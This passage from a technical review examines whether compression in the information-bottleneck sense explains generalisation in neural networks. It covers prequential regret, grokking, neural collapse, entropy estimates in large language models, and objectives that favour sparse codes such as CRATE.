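|---|---|---|
| First 100 labels | 0.5 | 100 |
| Next 100 | 0.6 | 74 |
| Next 200 | 0.8 | 64 |
| Last 400 | 0.95 | 30 |

The total is 268 bits. If the fully trained network gives each of the 800 labels a probability of 0.99, it could encode them in 12 bits. The difference, 256 bits, is the prequential regret. If the labels were coin flips, every block would take a full bit per label, and a network that later memorised them would have a regret of about 788 bits.

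By the end, Bob can reproduce the trained weights, so the extra bits must in some sense contain a description of them. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least as large as a certain description length of the weights. They also show that this kind of length limits the encoder term in the theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues. The regret proof requires that the network fit its training labels well and that its weights not come close to uniquely identifying those labels. This condition excludes strong memorisation, the case a theory of generalisation most needs to cover. Nobody can check it directly in a real network.

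A worse problem is that their generalisation bound for deterministic training, as printed, never excludes any outcome. The bound concerns a pool of examples split at random into training and test sets, and the description has to include the split. With two training and two test examples, there are six possible splits. If the network gets both training examples right and both test examples wrong, a random split has a 1/6 chance of separating them this way. The bound excludes only outcomes with a chance below δ/12, where δ is less than 1, so it allows this complete failure. The same calculation works for sets of any size.

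The experimental results are more useful. Yang and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10, using the same range of settings as 540 networks that Kawaguchi and colleagues had trained. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the gap between training and test performance:

| Measure | Correlation with gap in loss | Correlation with gap in error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
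| Superfluous information, lowest of any layer | 0.71 | 0.56 | Kawaguchi and colleagues |
| Information in all the weights | 0.29 | 0.12 | Kawaguchi and colleagues |
| Sum of superfluous information and information in the encoder, lowest of any layer | 0.85 | 0.76 | Kawaguchi and colleagues |
| Prequential regret | 0.92 | 0.92 | Yang and colleagues |

These results support the claim that compression of both activations and weights accompanies generalisation. The advantage of adding the encoder term depends partly on the statistic used. For ranking the networks by their gap in loss, input information averaged across layers does almost as well as the best sum (0.85 compared with 0.86). The information values also depend on noise added for the analysis.

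The high correlation for regret is partly to be expected, because regret is close to a sum of generalisation gaps at smaller training sizes. Each block's code length measures how well the network predicts labels before training on them, while the final network's code length measures how well it fits labels it has already seen. Regret therefore predicts generalisation well for the same reason that performance on held-out data does, whether or not short descriptions explain why networks generalise. Yang and colleagues found similarly strong correlations across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100. However, three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, which cannot be an upper limit on any description length.

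### Grokking and neural collapse

Most networks improve on training and test examples at roughly the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether compression contributes to generalisation. In grokking, a network fits its training set first and starts to generalise to new inputs only much later, often suddenly. If compression explains generalisation, it should appear during or at the end of this delay.

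de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, report such a coincidence. They trained a small transformer on modular division and on the multiplication table for rearrangements of five objects. In modular division, the training error vanished after about 5,000 steps, but test accuracy reached its maximum only at about 100,000. Input information peaked near the end of fitting and then fell as the network generalised. The test error also rose and fell again, a pattern known as double descent, and its second fall began near the same point.

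They propose that in training generally, a network first fits the data quickly, then compresses more slowly, discarding irrelevant details. On the second task, compression again coincided with generalisation, over a longer timescale. But matching times on two small tasks are evidence only that compression accompanies generalisation, since something else could cause both.

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, propose a common cause for grokking and information bottleneck compression. In neural collapse, all training examples of a class end up with nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer. Their theory depends on V, the average squared distance between an input's activations and its class mean, after scaling by the layer's largest activation length. V covers all inputs from the data source, not just the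 training examples.

For two classes with the same V, their limit on the test error is

error ≤ 1 / (1 + m²/V)

where m is the distance from each class mean to the decision boundary, on the correct side and in the same scaled units. With m = 0.5, reducing V from 0.25 to 0.01 lowers the limit from 50% to about 4%. V also limits the superfluous information. If the analysis adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² in the same units,

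I(X;T|Y) ≤ V/(2σ²) nats

With σ = 0.1, the same reduction in V lowers this limit from 18 bits to 0.7. Tighter clusters can therefore produce both compression and better generalisation, without either causing the other.

They explain the delay with results on gradient descent with weight decay. The number of steps sufficient for fitting is proportional to 1/η, where η is the step size. The number sufficient for neural collapse is proportional to 1/(λη), where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Making λ ten times smaller therefore multiplies the number for collapse by ten but doesn't change the number for fitting. The proof assumes squared error, smooth activation functions, layers that narrow with depth, and particular starting weights.

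The experiments fit this account. Sakamoto and Sato induced grokking in a ReLU network on MNIST by making its starting weights eight times larger than usual. Test accuracy improved as the training clusters tightened, not when the network first fitted the training set, and stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. Estimates of superfluous information also fell earlier, though with the strongest weight decay they fell slightly after the clusters tightened. These estimates came from versions of the data compressed to four numbers, and some were negative, although true mutual information cannot be negative.

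The theory supports a form of sufficiency, but only if V is also small for new inputs. If new cats land near the average cat and far from the boundary, the network will classify them correctly, so assuming that V is small for new inputs assumes much of what needs explaining. Sakamoto and Sato prove that V on new inputs approaches its value on the training set as the number of examples per class grows, but their bound on the difference contains the product of the layers' weight norms, which can be large. Their account also doesn't cover the experiments by de Mello Koch and Ghosh, who observed grokking without weight decay. Without weight decay (λ = 0), the predicted time for collapse is infinite, and Sakamoto and Sato leave this case as an open question.

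Networks can also generalise without the tight clusters of neural collapse. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded loose, poorly separated clusters. The clusters became looser through most of training, but training and validation accuracy were about the same as without the extra term. They also found that in a transformer that grokked modular arithmetic, clusters began to tighten during memorisation, before the network generalised.

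Han and colleagues propose that a network needs relative flatness instead to generalise, meaning that small changes to its last-layer weights barely affect the loss, after allowing for the size of the weights. Penalising flat solutions throughout training kept validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 60%, compared with 78% at best. When they removed the penalty partway through, accuracy recovered. However, they note that the penalty conflicts with the ordinary loss, so some of the drop may come from this conflict rather than from the lack of flatness.

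### When tight clusters keep more information

If neural collapse caused information to fall in general, trained networks with tighter clusters should keep less input information. Adilova and colleagues tested this in their 2026 comparison of about 500 models, which covered eight architectures and five datasets of images and text. They measured clustering with the score

NC = 1/(c(c−1)) · Σ (Varᵢ + Varⱼ) / ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²

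where c is the number of classes, Varᵢ is the spread of class i around its mean μᵢ, and the sum runs over all pairs of classes. A low score means tight, well-separated clusters.

Half of the set-ups used a conditional entropy bottleneck, in which the network learns how much noise to add for each input and the loss penalises superfluous information. The researchers varied the weight on correct classification relative to this penalty. The other half used continuous dropout, with a separate term that encouraged or discouraged clustering.

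A lower clustering score means tighter clusters. In the bottleneck networks, the rank correlation between superfluous information and this score was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data. In the dropout networks, the correlation between input information and the score was −0.46. Tighter clusters were therefore associated with more information, contrary to expectation. In the bottleneck networks, more information was also associated with higher accuracy, because giving more weight to correct classification increased both.

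A network can reduce the information its activations carry about the input by adding noise while its clusters remain loose. If a class is Gaussian with variance v along one direction of activation space, and the noise has variance σ², the activations carry ½ log₂(1 + v/σ²) bits about which member of the class the network received. A tight cluster with v = 0.01 and σ² = 0.0001 keeps 3.3 bits, whereas a loose one with v = 1 and σ² = 1 keeps 0.5 bits.

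This doesn't contradict Sakamoto and Sato's theorem, which assumes that the noise stays fixed relative to the largest activation. Under that condition, tightening the clusters lowers the limit on superfluous information. In the bottleneck networks, training changes the noise as well as the clusters, so one kind of compression can increase while the other decreases.

The correlation also varied among the dropout networks: it was −0.54, 0.27 and 0.37 in three groups. The first group used CIFAR-100, while the other two used the same architecture with different settings of the clustering term. Adilova and colleagues describe the three groups as underfitting, normal and overfitting, and suggest that generalisation may influence both the clusters and the information, a conjecture they leave for future work. To get enough variation in either measure, they had to include networks that slightly underfitted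 or overfitted, so the experiment could not vary compression while keeping generalisation fixed.

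## Whether large language models compress as the theory predicts

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Its layers have thousands of neurons, far too many for the binning that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used. Training often uses each text only once, so the loss flattens gradually and never reaches zero. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, and concludes that these models end up close to an optimal compression of their training data.

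### Estimating entropy with anchor points

Conklin and colleagues use the soft-entropy estimator from *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), Conklin's doctoral thesis. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Scale the activations for each token to length 1, which makes them a point on a sphere.
2. Choose 100 anchor points at random on the same sphere.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the token's point and each anchor, and divide it by a constant called the temperature. A softmax function turns the 100 results into shares that add up to 1, with the nearest anchors getting the largest shares.
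4. Average the shares over all tokens in the sample, calculate the entropy of the result, and divide by log 100 so that it lies between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat step 4 separately for each group of tokens with the same input, such as every occurrence of "cat". The overall entropy minus the average entropy within the groups is the input information.

The final figure is the average over all layers, so it cannot show which layers compress.

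A small example has two neurons, a temperature of 0.5, four anchors at right angles, and a text containing only two words, which are equally common. If all activations for the first word point at an anchor and all activations for the second point the opposite way, the overall entropy is 0.87, the entropy within each group is 0.53, and the estimate is 0.34. If the two directions are only 20 degrees apart, the activations still determine the word, but the estimate falls to 0.01.

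The estimator therefore works like binning with blurred edges. It can indicate compression when groups of activations have only moved closer together, a weakness of binning that *Representations as Language* (2024) acknowledges. Conklin and colleagues adjust the temperature to the width of the layer, which makes models of different widths comparable but does not remove the blur.

Scaling activations to length 1 also discards any information in their length. Conklin and colleagues cite evidence that length mostly encodes how common a word is, but word frequency is still information about the input.

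With 100 anchors, the estimate cannot exceed 6.6 bits. The highest token-level value for any finished model was 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1, or about 1 bit, whereas identifying one token out of 50,000 can take up to 15.6 bits. Conklin and colleagues claim only to compare models on the same data, not to measure the true entropy. The estimator seems fairly stable for that purpose, since the 7-billion-parameter model showed the same two phases with 50 anchors and with three different collections of text.

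### Short sequences in place of full contexts

The true input at each position is all the preceding text, up to 512 tokens in this study. Hardly any text of that length occurs twice, so there are almost no groups of tokens with the same input. Conklin and colleagues instead group tokens by the current token alone or by the last two, three or four tokens. As the label, they use the same number of following tokens. They look beyond the next token because errors on later tokens also shape the current activations during training. The main sample is 10,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages.

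Longer sequences are closer to the real input, but many are rare. If a sequence occurs only once, its group contains a single activation, and the estimator counts all the information it measures in that activation as information about the sequence. If the sequence that follows it also occurs only once, the estimator counts the same amount as information about the label. The two estimates therefore approach each other as sequences get rarer, whatever the model has learned.

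Conklin and colleagues treat a small gap between the two estimates as a sign of good compression, and they find smaller gaps for longer sequences. They suggest that training favours representing tokens in context. Rare sequences could also produce some of this effect, and Conklin and colleagues call the four-token estimates noisy.

### Expansion and compression during training

The main experiments follow OLMo2, a family of models with published checkpoints (copies saved during training). In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, input information and label information both rose at first. Later, when the 7-billion-parameter model's loss began to flatten, its token-level input information fell while its label information held steady, as the 2015 theory predicts. For three- and four-token sequences, both fell. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the text before a given point and the text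 after it are so alike that a model cannot easily discard information about one without losing information about the other.

The 1-billion model expanded too, but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the supposed optimum. Conklin and colleagues conclude that a model may need a certain size to compress data of a given complexity. They also examined two other families, Pythia and SmolLM2, and the results there don't depend on size alone:

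| Model | Training tokens per parameter (approximate) | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 43 | Still expanding |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 210 | Compresses |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 570 | Compresses and approaches the optimum |
| OLMo2, 1 billion | 4,000 | Drifts away from the optimum |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 6,500 | Some compression, but does not approach the optimum |

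Conklin and colleagues explain that the larger Pythia model had too little training, while the smaller one had less data to compress than its OLMo2 counterpart. Compression may need enough training to begin and may fail when there is too much data for the model's size, but an explanation with two adjustable limits could fit almost any result from five models, especially since the families also differ in data and training methods.

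### Whether the compression is optimal

To call a compression optimal, one has to know the information curve. Conklin and colleagues tried to calculate it by repeatedly updating the three bottleneck equations, but this stopped converging for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. They instead use the line

I(X;T) = I(T;Y)

on which every bit about the input is also a bit about the label. Their measure of optimality is the ratio of label information to input information, which is 1 on the line. They acknowledge that the line is generally looser than the true curve.

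The curve follows this line only when the input determines the label, as in the noise-free case that Kolchinsky and colleagues studied. The word "the" does not determine the next word, so even its best representation has a ratio below 1. The best ratio also changes along the curve. For the four photographs, it is just over 0.6 at β = 1.6 and 0.54 at β = 4, although both representations are optimal. A model can therefore raise its ratio by keeping less information, without getting closer to the curve.

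Replacing the full context with a short sequence also means that the line is not a strict limit. The data processing inequality guarantees the limit only if the activations depend only on X. When X is the current token, they also depend on all the earlier text. After "the United States of", for example, a layer may contain a good prediction of "America", which the token "of" alone could not provide. The layer's label information could then exceed its input information.

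Conklin and colleagues placed 75 finished models in the information plane and found most of them clustered near the line. This clustering doesn't show that any of the models is optimal. The training results support the weaker claim that the estimated ratio rises late in training in the larger OLMo2 models.

### The link to benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following:

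| Measure | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Token-level input information | −0.38 |
| Token-level label information | 0.08 |
| Ratio of label to input information | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two responses people preferred | 0.76 |

Better models thus tended to keep less information about the current token and have a higher ratio. The ratio did not predict scores on the instruction-following benchmark (correlation 0.07). Information about preferences predicted those scores better (0.39), but people also tend to prefer correct answers, so this measure may partly reflect how capable a model is.

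A rank correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about 27% of the variation in rank. Models from one family share much of their data and training, so 47 models provide less evidence than 47 independent cases would. Conklin and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling for the number of parameters, but they did not change a model's compression while keeping everything else fixed, so better data could still improve both the ratio and the scores.

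In an accompanying essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin argues that models generalise because they have to forget, and notes that training turns tens of terabytes of text into a model measured in gigabytes. But this concerns the information in the weights, whereas the experiments measure activations. Benchmark scores also differ from the generalisation error in the earlier theory.

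### Compression measured by effective rank

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, provide a partial check with a different measure. They take the last layer's activations for the final token of many passages and find the main directions in which these vary. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective rank is

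exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

In both OLMo2 and Pythia, the effective rank collapsed, grew two- to threefold, and then fell again. During the growth, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came during the second fall. Unlike Conklin and colleagues, Li and colleagues found this second fall even in models with fewer than a billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training, so there may be more than one cycle.

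But the effective rank can fall without any loss of information. If two neurons vary independently by the same amount, their effective rank is 2. Multiplying one neuron's activations by ten lowers the effective rank to about 1.06, but dividing them by ten restores the original activations exactly.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows why this matters in practice. They removed some directions from the activations and tested the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

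| Model | All directions | Without the ten largest | Only the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% |

The directions with the most variance were almost unnecessary for this task, and the many directions with less variance contained the information needed for it. Variance concentrated in a few directions is therefore not evidence that a model has discarded the rest.

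Li and colleagues also reproduced the phases in a small linear model trained by gradient descent. Frequent classes separated first, and rare ones later had to share the directions that were already strong. The late compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, when there were as many dimensions as classes, or when squared error replaced the usual classification loss. This mechanism is a plausible cause of late compression that doesn't require random diffusion of the weights, although a transformer is very different from a linear model.

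### The dip in the middle layers

A similar measure suggests that compression varies with depth. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues, including Shwartz-Ziv, calculated a related entropy from the activations of all the tokens in a passage. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. The drop grew during training and was deeper in larger Pythia models. In BERT, which reads text in both directions, entropy stayed high throughout.

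They found a similar dip in an image model that predicts one patch at a time, and concluded that this kind of prediction creates an information bottleneck halfway through the network. Averaged over 32 text tasks, middle layers also outperformed the last layer by 2% to 16%, depending on the model.

By the data processing inequality, however, later layers cannot regain information about the passage that the middle layers have lost. The recovery therefore means that the dip at least partly reflects a change in how the activations are arranged.

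*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) identifies the main cause as extremely large activations on the token that marks the beginning of the text. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens whose activations all have length 1 and point at right angles to one another. The entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If the first token's activations become 100 times longer, the entropy drops to 0.14 bits, even though the other 99 tokens have not changed. Conklin and colleagues' estimator avoids this problem because it does not depend on the activations' length.

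### Following features through training

Researchers can also look for phases by using sparse autoencoders to track which features appear and disappear during training. Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint would learn different dictionaries, so researchers use a crosscoder, which describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared sparse code. Each feature has a separate vector for each checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present there.

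In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help continue a repeated sequence appeared mostly after step 10,000.

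Before step 1,000, the models quickly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Ge and colleagues therefore divide training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase, which they call "deeply consistent" with fitting and compression. Conklin and colleagues cite this as agreeing with their results.

The resemblance is weak. To measure superposition, Ge and colleagues added up the share of a dimension that each feature gets, using the formula from Elhage and colleagues. The total first fell and then rose, which is the opposite order to expansion and compression. A fall in this total means that feature directions overlap more, not that the layer has fewer bits about its input. The timing doesn't match either, as the 6.9-billion Pythia model shows:

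| Study | Measure | Result for Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Total share of dimensions, middle layer | Falls, then rises, with the turn near step 1,000 |
| Li and colleagues | Effective rank, last layer | Collapses, expands, then compresses |
| Conklin and colleagues | Soft entropy, average of all layers | Still expanding late in training |

Step 1,000 is only about 0.7% of the way through training. If the model was still expanding near the end of training, the formation of features at step 1,000 cannot mark the start of compression as Conklin and colleagues define it.

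Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found a change at a similar point in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, a range that includes step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens), the model's accuracy on grammatical agreement rose from about 50% to over 90%, and its middle-layer activations changed sharply. In the first-generation OLMo model of the same size, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing until 3 trillion.

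Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to correct answers at different training checkpoints. Early features often detected fragments such as "-ists", while later ones detected broader categories, such as prepositions or plural nouns for people. Replacing many specific features with a general one would be compression of the kind the information bottleneck describes. But some specific features remained important to the end of training, and the researchers did not measure whether total information fell.

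Training may also have more than one turning point. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked 12 properties of text, such as parts of speech and word frequency, in two smaller Pythia models. They measured how strongly the loss depended on the directions that represent each property, compared with a control. For most grammatical and semantic properties, this dependence peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, but for some properties it rose again much later. Linear classifiers usually kept getting better at reading the properties throughout training. If the models were discarding information about their input at that stage, they mostly kept information about these properties.

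## Whether one objective can produce both compression and sparsity

Minimising the information bottleneck objective does not by itself produce a sparse code, because reversible changes to a layer's activations can alter their sparsity but never their mutual information with other variables. To produce both compression and sparsity, the objective needs an additional term or constraint.

### Two codes at the same point

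Suppose a layer has four neurons, one for each of the four photographs. A second layer contains a rotated copy of the same code:

| Photograph | Sparse code | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (½, ½, ½, ½) |
| b | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (½, −½, ½, −½) |
| c | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −½, −½) |
| d | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (½, −½, −½, ½) |

Each photograph activates one neuron in the sparse code and all four in the rotated copy. But the rotation is reversible, so both layers carry 2 bits of information about the input and 0.53 bits about the label. They therefore have the same score on the bottleneck objective, 2 − 0.53β, for every value of β.

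Noise that is equally strong in every direction doesn't break this tie, because rotating the noise leaves its distribution unchanged. The plain bottleneck objective therefore cannot favour sparse features.

This helps to explain why Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the interpretation of single neurons meaningless, while researchers who use sparse coding look for meaningful directions. The two views are compatible up to a point. If a rotation Q turns the activations x into Qx, it also turns a dictionary D into QD, and

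‖Qx − QDz‖ = ‖x − Dz‖

The same sparse code z therefore describes both layers equally well. A feature can be a meaningful direction even if no single neuron corresponds to it.

The views conflict only if one concludes that a layer's two information values are all that is worth describing about it. A reversible, nonlinear scrambling of the activations would preserve both values but destroy the directions. Rotation also matters in real networks, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and never gives a negative output. A ReLU layer could therefore produce the sparse code above but not its rotated copy.

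### Adding a preference for sparse codes

Chalk, Marre and Tkacik (2016), in *Relevant sparse codes with variational information bottleneck*, derived a version of the bottleneck that does favour sparse codes. They started from a practical problem, which is that the three bottleneck equations become intractable when the data have many dimensions and are not Gaussian. Their objective is to maximise I(T;Y) − γ I(X;T), where γ is 1/β. The input information is

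I(X;T) = average of log p(t|x) − average of log p(t)

Here p(t) is the overall distribution of the layer's states, which is hard to calculate. Chalk and colleagues replace it with a simpler distribution q(t) of their choice:

I(X;T) ≤ average of log p(t|x) − average of log q(t)

The right-hand side exceeds the true value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(t) and q(t), which is never negative. Keeping the right-hand side low therefore keeps the input information low. But the bound also gives each state a penalty of −log q(t), so the choice of q determines which states are penalized least. The table compares three choices of q for the codes (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), which have the same length, and omits constants.

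| Distribution q for each neuron | Price of activation t (nats) | Price of (1, 0) | Price of (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | t²/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Laplace | Size of t | 1 | 1.41 |
| Student-t, shape 1 | ln(1 + t²) | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The Gaussian penalty depends only on the length of the code vector, so rotating the code doesn't change it. The Laplace and Student-t distributions have heavier tails, meaning very large values are less rare than under a Gaussian. Both penalize a concentrated code less than a spread-out code of the same length.

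The label information needs a bound as well. Chalk and colleagues use a linear decoder U with Gaussian errors, which turns the label term into a squared prediction error. With a Laplace q of scale s and errors of variance σ², the quantity to minimise contains

½‖y − Ut‖² + (γσ²/s)‖t‖₁

If Y is the input itself, this is the sparse coding objective, with U as the dictionary and λ = γσ²/s. The sparsity penalty is then proportional to γ, the bottleneck's penalty per bit of input information. Unlike ordinary sparse coding, the full objective also has a term that favors noisy responses, because noise reduces the information they carry.

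The preference for sparsity comes entirely from restricting q. If q could take any form, the best choice would be p(t), the bound would be exact, and rotating the representation would again leave the objective unchanged. Chalk and colleagues compare q to the prior in a statistical model, which is an assumption made before seeing the data. The data can still support that assumption. If inputs are sums of a few independent causes, a q that treats the neurons as independent and heavy-tailed fits best when each neuron follows one cause.

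Chalk and colleagues used a Student-t distribution for q and let the algorithm learn how heavy its tails should be for each neuron. The algorithm repeatedly fits q and the decoder to the current responses, then improves the encoder. A neuron whose responses are not sparse can end up with a nearly Gaussian q.

### Recovering bars from noisy images

To test the method, Chalk and colleagues made 10,000 artificial image patches of 9 by 9 pixels, each the sum of three bars with random positions and angles. The input X was a patch with added noise, and Y was the clean patch. The sparse version learned directions that looked like the original bars. A version with the same linear encoder and decoder but a Gaussian q did not learn such directions.

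The sparse version also kept slightly more information about the label for the same amount of information about the input. The Gaussian version did barely better than adding noise to every pixel. The images were sums of a few bars, which suited the sparse assumption, so the experiment shows that the method can find sparse causes where they exist.

A second experiment showed how the method differs from ordinary sparse coding. Chalk and colleagues made the noise correlated along the vertical direction, so that it resembled vertical bars. The learned code then largely excluded vertical features, because the noise made them unreliable evidence about the clean patch. It could not reconstruct a vertical bar even from an image with no noise. Ordinary sparse coding is optimized only to describe the input, so its objective does not favor leaving these features out.

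Their last experiments used a nonlinear encoder to reconstruct the hidden middle of a patch from the two outermost columns on each side. The sparse version filled in a bar when segments of it appeared on both sides, but not when a segment appeared on only one. Some neurons responded strongly only when both segments were present. The bottleneck objective can favor such a feature because it helps predict the hidden middle, while reconstructing the input alone does not require it.

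### When sparse responses are the best ones

A later paper by the same researchers, *Toward a unified theory of efficient, predictive, and sparse coding* (Chalk, Marre and Tkačik, 2018), combines several theories of sensory neurons in one framework that addresses when a system should use a sparse code. Efficient coding holds that neurons carry as much information as their constraints allow, while predictive coding holds that they carry only what helps to predict the future. According to IST Austria's summary, *Unifying the theories of neural information encoding* (2017), the best code depends on the noise, the task and the complexity of the signal. Each older theory covers only part of the possible range.

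Coding for the future instead of the past can reverse a prediction about correlations. With little noise, a code for the past should always remove correlations from its inputs, but a code for the future may remove them or add to them, depending on the statistics of the input.

The task also affects sparsity. The researchers moved a viewpoint randomly over a natural scene and compared neurons that encode the past with neurons that encode the future. Liu (2020) explains in *Unifying efficient coding, predictive coding and sparse coding (part II)* that only the neurons encoding the past became selective for the direction of motion. A sparse code requires neurons to fire at precise moments, which requires collecting evidence over time. Waiting for that evidence is a disadvantage when predicting what comes next.

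Even for inputs with sparse causes, the best code may be less sparse for some tasks than for others. The theory concerns what sensory neurons should do under stated constraints and does not cover the training of deep networks.

### Restricting the decoder instead

Another way to break the invariance is to count only the information that a particular kind of predictor can use. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, object that the ordinary bottleneck treats a hopelessly tangled representation as equal to one that a simple classifier could read. For a chosen family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, they use a measure that other researchers had introduced:

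I_V(T→Y) = H(Y) − lowest average of log₂ 1/f(Y|T), over all f in V

Here f(Y|T) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label. If V contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary mutual information.

For example, a layer with two neurons could put the cats at (0, 0) and (0, 1) and the dogs at (1, 0) and (1, 1). A linear classifier can then get all 0.53 bits of label information from the first neuron alone. If the layer instead puts the cats at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the dogs at the other two corners, no straight line separates them. The best linear classifier then gets 0 bits, although the ordinary label information is still 0.53 bits.

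Dubois and colleagues change the compression term in the same way. They penalise only the information that a predictor in V can use to tell apart examples with the same label, rather than all information about the input. They train extra classifiers on the layer to predict random labels within each class, such as 0 for one cat and 1 for another. The encoder receives these classifiers' gradients with the sign reversed, so it learns to stop them from predicting these random labels.

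The paper proves that when the input determines the label and a representation is optimal in this sense, every predictor in V that fits the training data as well as possible also achieves the best possible performance on new data. Across 562 networks, better generalisation correlated strongly with hidden layers making less of this within-class information available.

This approach rewards representations that are easy to read, but not sparsity. A linear classifier can absorb any rotation into its weights, so a sparse code and its rotated copy score equally when the predictors are linear. The decoder restriction rules out codes that are hard to read, and the heavy-tailed q of Chalk and colleagues selects the sparse code from those that remain.

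### Sparse rate reduction

A group led by Yi Ma has built a third kind of objective into a complete network. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, propose that a representation should maximise

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z;U) − λ‖Z‖₀

Z holds the activations of N tokens, with d numbers for each token. (In an image, a token is a small patch.) The first term is a coding rate:

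R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/Nε²) ZZᵀ)

The first term, the coding rate, estimates how many bits it takes to record the tokens to within a precision ε, treating them as samples from one Gaussian. The second term, Rᶜ, projects the tokens onto several subspaces (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents) and adds up the coding rates within them. The matrices U₁ to U_K define these subspaces. ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero activations. The objective is therefore higher when the tokens are spread out overall, compact within each subspace and mostly zero.

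For two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with two subspaces along the axes and a precision of 0.1, R is 6.66 bits and Rᶜ is 5.67 bits, a difference of 0.99 bits. Rotating the tokens and the subspaces by 45 degrees changes neither rate, but it raises the number of non-zero activations from two to four. Yu and colleagues give this invariance as their reason for adding the sparsity term. Their single objective is thus a compression measure plus a separate penalty that favors representations aligned with individual neurons.

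This compression also differs from the bottleneck's. In the longer version of the paper, Yu and colleagues argue that a label is the wrong standard for models that learn general representations before anyone chooses a task. Such representations must keep nearly all the essential information about the data. Their objective therefore measures geometric compression at a chosen precision, without using labels or mutual information with the input. A layer can reduce Rᶜ while keeping every input distinguishable.

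### How a CRATE layer works

Yu and colleagues turn this objective into a network by making each layer one step of an optimisation procedure. The network is called CRATE, for Coding Rate Transformer, and each layer has two parts.

The first part should lower Rᶜ, and it closely resembles attention:

1. Project every token onto each subspace. Each subspace plays the role of one attention head.
2. Within a subspace, take the dot product of each token with every token, and use a softmax to turn the results into shares.
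3. Use these shares to calculate a weighted average of the projected tokens, in which similar tokens count most.
4. Map the averages back to the full space and add them to the original tokens.

Averaging similar tokens should draw them together within a subspace, so that fewer bits can describe them. Ordinary attention follows the same steps but learns separate query, key and value matrices, where CRATE uses one matrix for all three. Yu and colleagues also reach an attention-like formula by deriving the best way to remove noise from a token that lies near one of several subspaces.

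The second part makes the tokens sparse with one round of ISTA, using the tokens as both the input to describe and the first guess at the code. The dictionary D has as many directions as the layer has neurons, and Yu and colleagues assume that these directions are nearly at right angles. Applying D is then almost a rotation, so it barely changes R, and the ISTA step can make the tokens sparse without undoing their spread. However, a dictionary of this size has no room for more features than neurons. The wide MLPs of ordinary transformers are closer to an overcomplete dictionary.

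The objective determines only the form of the layers. Ordinary training on a classification loss then sets separate subspaces and dictionaries for each layer. That loss does not reward sparse rate reduction, so measurements are needed to determine whether trained layers perform it.

### Layer-by-layer measurements and accuracy

Yu and colleagues measured both parts of the layer on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In trained networks, Rᶜ and the share of non-zero activations fell from layer to layer in most cases. The last layer was less sparse, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the classifier that follows it. Untrained networks were much less effective at reducing the two quantities. The learned subspaces also overlapped little, as the derivation assumes.

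They compared CRATE with the Vision Transformer (ViT), the standard transformer for images:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.1 | 66.7% | 78.9% |
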